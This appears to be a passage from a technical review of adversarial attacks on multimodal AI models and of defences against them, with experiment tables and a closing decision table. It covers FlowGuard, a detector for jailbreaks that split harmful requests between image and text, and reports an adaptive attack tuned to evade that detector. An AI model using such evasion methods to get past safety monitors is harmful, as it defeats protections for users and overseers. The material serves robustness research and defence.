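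Information that is common to different models may not be common to images and text. The texture of a dog's fur, for example, might affect every image encoder but appear in no caption. Conversely, one model may represent a concept in both images and text in a way that no other model does, so a perturbation tailored to that representation may fail on other models.

*MAA* (2025) attributes poor transfer to perturbations that rely too heavily on features specific to the source model. It addresses this by varying low-level image details during the search for a perturbation. Captions rarely describe such details, so an attack meant to disrupt the relationship between image and text can transfer better by varying content that the two modalities do not share.

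Some evidence suggests that the two senses overlap. Jia, in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, found that inactive dimensions can dominate the similarity between vectors and make an attack depend on one model. Restricting the comparison to a subspace derived from a collection of meaningful texts improved transfer. Different models may represent what captions describe more similarly than they represent the rest of an image. But removing noisy dimensions could help for other reasons, so a random subspace of the same size would be a useful control.

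Cai's *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers Against Large Vision-Language Models* uses mutual information directly. The method separates an attacked image into adversarial and benign patterns, then raises the mutual information between the adversarial patterns and the model's output while lowering it for the benign ones. This improved the attack's transfer across models and prompts. However, these quantities describe which patterns influence the output, not what the patterns reveal about the right answer, so they don't correspond to R, U1, U2 or S.

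Failures to transfer are also informative. The supplement to *Set-level Guidance Attack* reports that examples built on ALBEF did not succeed at a similar rate against TCL, although the two models differ only in their training objectives. Lu also found that attacking both modalities transferred better than attacking either one alone. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that a perturbation can weaken when transferred between models that rely heavily on fusion and contrastive models with two encoders, because they align the modalities differently.

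When a second model still matches an attacked image with the right caption, the attack cannot have removed the shared content from the image, because no model could then have recovered it. The first model's error comes from how it processes the image. If the attack also transfers to the second model, the shared content may still be present, since both models can make the same error on an intact image.

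### Attacks and the gap between regions

Images and texts occupy separate regions of the common space even after contrastive training, which should bring matching pairs together. Researchers call this separation the *modality gap*. Because of it, an image can match a text better than any competing image does and still lie some distance from that text.

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, exploited this with an attack called CrossFire. For example, an attacker might want a model to treat an unrelated image as "A huge tiger". CrossFire generates a picture of a tiger with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and moves the unrelated image's vector towards the picture's vector instead of the text's. The researchers attacked ImageBind, an encoder for several modalities, and passed the resulting vectors to another image generator. They then used a classifier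 to assign each output one of ten animal labels. The table gives results for 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Pixel limit | Similarity to text target | Tigers generated, text target | Similarity to picture target | Tigers generated, picture target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |
| 4/255 | 0.72 | 48% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 16/255 | 0.93 | 51% | 0.97 | 98% |
| 32/255 | 0.96 | 57% | 0.99 | 99% |

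Before any attack, the photographs had a similarity of 0.42 to the picture of a tiger but only 0.03 to the text. Since none of them led to a tiger, much of the 0.42 is probably due to both inputs being images. The two similarity columns are therefore not on the same scale.

In the text-target column, the similarity of 0.96 is very close, yet only 57% of the generated images were tigers. The target's position may be the reason, because the image generator may work poorly with vectors from the text region. Its content may also be the reason, because the picture of a tiger contains details that the three-word text does not, such as fur, posture and background. CrossFire changes both the position and the content of the target, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also used only one target concept for images.

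*GapAttack* keeps the text target and controls the position separately. It defines the *modality axis* as the direction ĝ from the average image vector to the average text vector, then maximises

z·t + λ (t − z)·ĝ

where z is the perturbed image's vector and t is the target text's. The first term measures similarity to the target, and the second keeps the vector towards the image side of the axis. The researchers chose λ so that, at a similarity of 0.5, the attacked images had the same average position along the axis as clean ones. They did not use any captioner or image generator to set it.

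The experiment used 350 images and an open version of CLIP. The attack could change each pixel by at most 32/255, and each image had a randomly chosen target class. An attack on a captioner counted as successful if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best matched the generated caption. Clean images met this condition at most 2.0% of the time. The first two captioners in the table learned from image vectors, the third from text vectors, and all numbers are percentages.

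| Attack | Zero-shot classification | COCO captioner | Conceptual Captions captioner | Text-trained captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 100.0 | 44.0 | 55.7 | – |
| Similarity and a random direction | 99.7 | 37.1 | 48.6 | – |
| Similarity, image side | 100.0 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 72.0 |
| Similarity, text side | – | 36.0 | 38.6 | 57.4 |

Each number comes from the similarity level at which that attack did best, chosen after the results were known, so the attacks are not compared at equal similarity. The ImageBind tests, which used 100 images, did compare them at equal levels. Keeping the vector on the image side raised success rates for captioning and image generation at all five levels from 0.3 to 0.7. For example, captioning success rose from 45% to 56% at 0.7, and image generation success rose from 69% to 82% at 0.5.

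In retrieval, the image-side attack did better than similarity alone at three of nine similarity levels and worse at five. At a level of 0.9, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 57% for similarity alone. Images that never reached the required similarity counted as failures, which could account for part of that difference.

### Damage or only geometry

The different results for classifiers and captioners have a simple geometric explanation. Split the image's vector into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, z = aĝ + w, and do the same for a caption, t = bĝ + v. Their similarity is

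z·t = ab + w·v

If every class caption has the same position b, the term ab is the same for every class, so changing a shifts every score by the same amount and keeps their order. Because the vectors have length one, changing a also rescales w, but this too affects every class equally. Movement along the axis can therefore leave a zero-shot classifier's prediction unchanged, while it may change a captioner's output.

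*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this arrangement. Before training, the encoders place images and texts in two tight, separate clusters. Training first reduces the variation along the line between the clusters, then aligns matching pairs in the other directions. Once each image is closest to its own caption, the loss is almost zero, so further training does little to close the gap. Under the assumptions of the paper's proof, every pair ends up with the same gap, perpendicular to the differences within each modality.

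Adding the same vector to every image's representation is reversible, so it removes no information about any label, but it can still affect reliability. Small random noise e on a caption's vector t changes its squared distance from an image's vector z by about −2(z − t)·e, and this change is typically larger when the two vectors are farther apart. A wider gap between images and texts therefore increases the noise's effect without increasing the right caption's lead. When Chowers and colleagues moved the text vectors towards the images, the nearest neighbours became less likely to change under random noise and clean accuracy stayed the same. They also tested rounded vectors and rephrased texts, but not adversarial perturbations.

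In real models the separation is only approximately constant. *GapAttack* reports that the positions of clean images along the axis had a standard deviation of 5.3% of the distance between the two averages in CLIP, and 11.7% in ImageBind. These variations are small, but mutual information does not depend on scale, so they could still reveal something about an image. Testing this requires a probe that takes only the position along the axis as input.

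A direction that only images use may still encode information that texts share. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, compared how images and texts represent the same 65 object categories. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a small number of active features, separately on each modality. The mean cosine distance between a category's image direction and its text direction was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. An attack could therefore move an image's vector along a direction that no text uses and still damage a concept that both modalities express.

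The geometry may also explain why the image side was better for attacking the text-trained captioner, even though the captioner should have been more familiar with vectors on the text side. Suppose, using invented numbers, the target text has b = 0.5 and the attacker needs a total similarity of 0.5. On the text side, with a = 0.4, position contributes 0.2, so w·v has to be only 0.3. On the image side, with a = −0.4, position contributes −0.2, so w·v has to be 0.7. The image-side vector must therefore match the target's content much more closely to reach the same total similarity. Reporting w·v separately would test this explanation.

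The image-side attack was the most successful against all three captioners, even though it left the vectors at the average position of clean images along the axis. The damage therefore came from the target's content in the rest of the vector, not from movement along the axis. That content is false evidence about what the image shows.

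## Choosing test attacks and defences

A clean second input can replace only the information it shares with the attacked input, so the right defence depends on whether the attack damaged shared or complementary information. A robustness test should include enough kinds of attack to find out which.

### Attacks for each explanation

To test for a loss of complementary information, a researcher attacks each modality alone and compares the result with the removal test. If decoders refitted on the attacked features still fail, and the clean modality never contained the answer, no other modality can restore the missing information. The defence then has to make the attacked encoder harder to perturb.

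The same attacks can reveal that a model weighs its modalities badly. In that case, the clean modality alone would have been enough for a correct prediction, and the defence should limit the influence of the attacked one, as odd-one-out fusion and margin-based training do.

Single-modality attacks are too easy a test for a defence that relies on shared content, because the clean modality always keeps an intact copy of that content. The test needs joint attacks that push every modality towards the same wrong answer. For models with a common embedding space, it should also include attacks that steer an input towards a chosen target. Attacks computed on another model, such as the Individual and Common feature Attack, represent an attacker without access to the model under test.

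Damage to the interaction between inputs appears only in examples whose answer depends on both inputs. The attack should leave each input readable by itself. A defence that checks each input separately will then find nothing wrong, so it has to monitor the combined prediction.

### Dividing a joint attack's budget

A joint attack has to divide its total perturbation between the modalities. Dividing it equally is simplest, but can make a defence look better than it is. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* describes an attack that puts more of the perturbation into the modalities where the model is weaker.

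The attack perturbs each modality's encoded features, x_m, instead of the raw input. The size of a feature vector, ‖x_m‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the cap on the perturbation is a fraction λ of that size. If modality m receives a share w_m of the budget and the perturbation follows the gradient, the loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ λ · Σ_m w_m · ‖∇_m L‖ · ‖x_m‖

where ∇_m L is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_m. The product ‖∇_m L‖ · ‖x_m‖ is the estimated vulnerability of modality m. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to calculate it.

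If the approximation were exact, the best attack would spend the whole budget on the most vulnerable modality. The method spreads its risk instead. It rescales the vulnerabilities to values v_m that add up to 1, then sets

w_m = exp(v_m / T) / Σ_k exp(v_k / T)

A low temperature T concentrates the budget on the weakest modality, and a high one makes the shares nearly equal. At T = 0.5, the value used in the paper's tests, vulnerabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give shares of 60%, 22% and 18%.

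The experiment used CMU-MOSEI, a dataset for judging sentiment from text, sound and video, and four models that had each undergone a different kind of adversarial training. An example counted as robust if the model classified it correctly both before and after the attack. At λ = 0.5, switching PGD from equal to unequal shares lowered robustness by 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points. The most affected model fell from 61.7% to 53.6%, so testing it only with equal shares would have considerably overstated its robustness.

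### Training on gradient norms

The same estimate leads to a defence called VARMAT, which builds on fast adversarial training. Fast adversarial training saves time by creating each adversarial example in a single step. Several of these methods start each perturbation from the one they computed on the previous pass through the data, which works poorly if the budget keeps moving between modalities. Training directly on the unequal attack gave robustness to PGD on CMU-MOSEI of only 17.5% to 52.1%, depending on the underlying method.

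VARMAT therefore leaves the budget alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

β · Σ_m ‖∇_m L‖

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The modality with the steepest gradient contributes most to the sum, so flattening that gradient reduces the penalty most. With this penalty, robustness in the same test was 65.6% to 68.6%. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality gave slightly lower robustness, at 62.6% to 66.8%.

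The penalty leaves out the feature size ‖x_m‖, although the vulnerability estimate includes it. A version with the full product scored even higher, at 72.8% to 75.8%, when the cap on the attack was proportional to the feature size. Under such a cap, a model can score well by shrinking its features, because this also shrinks the attack. With a similar cap on the inputs instead, the full-product version scored only 2.8% to 29.5%, compared with 9.6% to 53.7% for VARMAT. A test's cap should not depend on a quantity that the defence can change.

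The table shows the largest gain, in per cent, on each of three datasets at λ = 0.5. UR-FUNNY is a dataset for detecting humour.

| Dataset | Attack | Robustness before | Robustness with VARMAT | Clean accuracy, before and with VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | PGD, equal shares | 55.8 | 68.5 | 78.8, 79.2 |
| UR-FUNNY | PGD, unequal shares | 35.8 | 58.0 | 62.5, 63.9 |
| AV-MNIST | One step, unequal shares | 1.6 | 12.7 | 67.7, 62.2 |

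These are best cases, and on AV-MNIST even the defended model fails on most examples. The attacks also start from the encoded features, so they test how the rest of the model handles disturbed features, but not whether a slight change to a real recording could disturb the features that much or more. Results on attacked inputs ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, which suggests that the whole system's protection depends heavily on the underlying training method.

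VARMAT doesn't distinguish between shared and complementary information. The gradient for sound can be steep because only the sound contains the answer, or because the model gives the sound too much weight. A flatter gradient helps in both cases, so VARMAT is a reasonable choice when the cause is uncertain, but its success isn't evidence for either explanation.

### Hardening an encoder without retraining it

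In zero-shot classification, all the information about the label is unique to the image, so no second input can repair an error and only a more robust encoding will help. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of classification on UniBind, which places six modalities in a common embedding space: images, video, thermal images, sound, three-dimensional shapes stored as point clouds, and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness.

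Even a perturbation of 2/255 was devastating. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 4.0% on photographs, from 70.6% to 7.7% on sounds, and from 71.8% to zero on point clouds. The researchers then built a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small additional network, called a head, on its output:

1. The head learns to reproduce the encoder's vectors for clean inputs.
2. The researchers continue its training on attacked inputs, with one of three goals. The head learns to return the vector of the clean input, to match the fixed vector for the right class, or to bring clean and attacked inputs of the same class together.

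The first goal lowered clean accuracy on sound by 51 percentage points. The table compares the other two goals, class matching and the contrastive goal of grouping inputs by class. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy at a perturbation of 8/255, both in per cent.

| Input | Original model | Class-matching head | Contrastive head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9, 0.3 | 63.8, 4.7 | 82.8, 5.3 |
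| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3, 12.5 | 51.1, 48.7 | 73.4, 30.2 |
| Event camera | 12.7, 2.7 | 14.1, 10.8 | 15.5, 10.1 |
| Point clouds | 71.8, 0.0 | 31.0, 61.5 | 49.6, 34.8 |
| Thermal images | 72.9, 0.2 | 74.5, 98.6 | 83.5, 17.6 |
| Sound | 70.6, 1.5 | 40.1, 48.3 | 63.5, 15.1 |

With the class-matching head, accuracy on point clouds, thermal images and sound was higher under attack than without one. These accuracies can't be the lowest an attacker could cause, because an attacker could leave the input unchanged. The thermal result may have arisen because, as with the always-flipped bit, the original model's answers could simply be reversed. The dataset has only two classes, person and background, and the original model was wrong on 99.8% of the attacked images, so a head that merely reversed its answers would be right on 99.8% of them.

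Such a shortcut is easier to learn because Liao and colleagues created the attacks in advance and did not update them as the head changed. A new attack, computed against the encoder and head together, could avoid the pattern the head has learned to undo. The contrastive head shows no such reversal, and its gains of 5 to 35 points are more believable, but it also needs to be tested against a new attack of this kind.

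A head also receives only the encoder's output, so by the data processing inequality it can't restore evidence that the encoder has lost. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough when the attack badly corrupts its vectors. That may be why both heads remained near 5% on photographs. If a probe refitted on attacked vectors also fails, the encoder needs adversarial training.

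### Using what a clean modality still has

If the attack damaged shared information, another modality may still contain the answer. The model then has to identify the false input and perform well without it. Odd-one-out fusion trains a model to do both. Research on missing modalities focuses on performing well without an input, and one recent method in that field is described in PID terms.

*Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) gives each modality a branch that produces two sets of features, one meant to hold redundant information and the other unique information. One training objective raises a lower bound on the mutual information between each modality's redundant features and a joint representation of all modalities. Because this alignment can discard information that only one modality contains, a second objective requires the two sets of features together to reconstruct the modality's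 original representation. If an input is missing at test time, Robult combines the predictions of the remaining branches.

The main experiments used labels for only 5% of the training examples and often gave the model only one modality at test time. On Food-101, Robult recognised 43.5% of dishes from text alone, 41.5% from photographs alone and 44.6% from both. The metric for Hateful Memes was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With only the image, Robult scored 0.596 and the next best method scored 0.528.

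The second objective mattered most when the model had only one modality. In a sentiment task with only sound, dropping this objective lowered the correlation between predicted and true sentiment from 0.085 to 0.005. With all modalities present, the correlation fell only from 0.247 to 0.239. This is consistent with the unique features holding information that the others can't supply, though a correlation of 0.085 is too weak to support a firm conclusion.

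Nguyen and colleagues did not test any adversarial attacks, and there is reason to doubt that Robult alone would defend against them. When all the inputs are present, Robult does not use the separate branches and predicts from the joint representation. An attacked input is still present, so it would feed into that representation. Robult could become part of a defence if a separate detector flagged the attacked modality and the system then treated it as missing. With two modalities, even a perfect detector would let the system recover at most R + U2, which is all the information the clean modality provides by itself.

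### Monitoring the fused prediction

A detector for broken interaction has to compare what the model predicts from each input alone with what it predicts from both together. FlowGuard, the defence in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, works this way. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, including those that split a harmful request between image and text so that each part looks harmless.

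FlowGuard runs the model once on the text alone, once on the image with a neutral request to describe it, and once on the image and text together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the reply, where a token is a word or part of a word. From these three distributions, P_text, P_image and P_both, it calculates four scores:

Visual uniqueness = D(P_both ‖ P_text)

Text uniqueness = D(P_both ‖ P_image)

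Redundancy = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)

Synergy = ½ · (H(P_text) + H(P_image)) − H(P_both)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the second distribution to predict outcomes of the first. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much distributions differ, which ranges from 0 to 1. H is entropy.

The detector learns only from harmless examples. It was trained on 10,000 ordinary questions about pictures, though about 2,000 were enough. It uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random values and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. It avoids training on attacks because a supervised classifier generalised poorly in the paper's comparison. Trained on the same four scores from one benchmark of unsafe inputs, the classifier had an AUC of 0.982 for telling attacks from harmless inputs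 on that benchmark, but only 0.612 and 0.558 on two others. The isolation forest scored between 0.878 and 0.915 on all three.

The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent. Each range covers three benchmarks and, where there was an attack, three attack methods.

| Input | No defence | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 36.8–39.6 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Attack through text | 48.2–58.4 | 8.6–14.2 |
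| Attack through image | 50.5–85.3 | 6.1–7.8 |
| Attack through both | 84.2–96.0 | 8.3–9.1 |

FlowGuard also flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. It needs only the model's token probabilities, not its parameters. On GPT-4.1-mini, which gives probabilities for only the most likely tokens, average attack success under FlowGuard was 10.4%. Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, did better than FlowGuard against text attacks on two of the three benchmarks, so the two defences could complement each other.

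Synergy was the most useful of the four scores for detecting attacks. Alone, it reached an AUC above 0.88 on the attack benchmarks, and removing it lowered the full detector's AUC by 0.125 on one benchmark and 0.110 on another. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, where the average synergy score fell below zero, FlowGuard cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 11.2%.

Redundancy had an AUC of about 0.32 on the benchmark of requests split between image and text. Guessing gives 0.5, so redundancy usually ranked attacks as more normal than harmless inputs. Reversing the score would give an AUC of about 0.68, so it does carry some information, but a detector trained only on harmless data can't learn that the score should be reversed.

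### What FlowGuard's scores measure

These scores don't establish that the attacks destroy synergy and leave redundancy intact, because they are only substitutes for the parts of a PID, as the paper acknowledges, and don't depend on the right answer. The one-bit tasks show how far the scores can be from the real parts. The first three rows of this table assume a decoder that always gives the correct probabilities, with modality 1 as the image and modality 2 as the text.

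| Task | Actual decomposition | Visual uniqueness | Text uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the label | R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the image has the label | U1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Label is the exclusive-or | S = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both copies always flipped, same decoder | R = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the exclusive-or task, both single-modality predictions are fifty-fifty. FlowGuard counts this as perfect agreement and returns the maximum redundancy, although the task has none. In the last row, every answer is wrong, but the scores match those for the clean copying task.

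A second doubt is that FlowGuard may partly detect how a model begins its reply to a harmful request, regardless of how the inputs interact. It identified harmful requests more reliably without an attack (AUCs of 0.971 to 0.974) than with one (0.901 to 0.954). It doesn't simply react to alarming words, because its accuracy fell only 2.6 points on harmless questions chosen to look sensitive. Measuring synergy for the same harmful requests before and after the attack would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the request's subject.

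None of this makes FlowGuard a poor defence. A score can be good at detecting attacks without measuring the quantity it is named after. The harder question is whether an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it. The researchers tested this by penalising the attack for moving the four scores away from their average on harmless inputs:

| Weight of the penalty | Attack success (%) | Detector's AUC |
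|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.518 |

The attack did not combine a high success rate with a good disguise at any of these weights. However, it aimed at the average harmless input, not at the detector's actual boundary, so a better-aimed attack might do more. The last row of the one-bit table also shows that the four scores don't rule out a perfect disguise, because they stay the same if the text, the image and the pair all lead to the same wrong answer with the same confidence as before. It is unclear whether an attacker can achieve this in a real language model.

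### Redundancy against synergy

These defences might suggest that, as a general rule, systems should store important information redundantly and rely less on synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes the trade-off. Redundancy makes a system robust. Synergy makes it efficient, since the number of ways to combine signals grows extremely fast as signals are added, but the failure of a single signal can destroy the synergy.

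The paper's evidence from AI comes from a study of language models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. They disabled attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and found that disabling the synergistic ones disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks. This supports the trade-off for components that stop working. However, a disabled component doesn't supply false evidence, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no adversarial attacks.

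Designers have limited control over the balance. The paper lists dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) and data augmentation as ways to increase redundancy. These methods may lead each encoder to retain more of the information the inputs share, but they can't recover from a soundtrack something that was only visible. Making the inputs themselves more redundant requires another source, such as a second camera or a different kind of sensor.

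Extra copies also protect much better against independent errors than against coordinated ones. The table gives the error rate of a majority vote among copies of a one-bit label when each copy is wrong in 10% of examples.

| Number of copies | Independent errors | Errors on the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |

A joint attack can produce results as bad as those in the right-hand column, or worse. If the attack flips every copy in every example, the vote is always wrong, however many copies there are.

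Whether redundancy makes such an attack harder depends on how the attacker is limited. Suppose the attacker can flip three copies in total. That is enough to defeat a majority vote among three or five copies, but not among seven, where the attacker would have to flip four. Many tests instead set a separate limit for each modality. If each limit is enough to flip one copy, the attacker can flip them all, and adding more copies doesn't help. A report on a redundant system should therefore give results for a fixed total limit as well as for separate limits. In practice, redundancy is most useful when the attacker can't reach every source.

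### Decision table

Several rows may apply to the same model. In every case, the researcher should recompute the attacks after adding the defence.

| Test result | Likely failure | Attacks to include | Defence to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked features no longer give the answer, and the clean modality never had it | Loss of complementary information | Each modality alone, over a range of caps, with a removal test | Adversarial training of that encoder, or a calibrated head if its output still holds the evidence | No other modality can restore the loss |
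| The clean modality alone would be right, but the model is wrong | Faulty weighing | Each modality alone, with a removal test | Odd-one-out fusion, margin-based training or VARMAT | With only two inputs, a disagreement doesn't show which one is false |
| Whichever attribute the modalities share suffers most | Shared content as the target | Joint attacks, and attacks towards a chosen target in the embedding space | Cross-checking against a clean modality; Robult after a detector has flagged the false input, though this is untested | Fails when every copy is false |
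| Each input is readable alone, but the combined answer is wrong | Broken interaction | Coordinated joint attacks on examples that need both inputs | Monitoring of the fused prediction, as in FlowGuard | Can block an answer but not correct it |
| All modalities support the same wrong answer | Corruption of every copy | Coordinated joint attacks with equal and unequal budgets | Hardening of every encoder, or a source that the attacker can't reach | Agreement between inputs is no longer evidence of safety |
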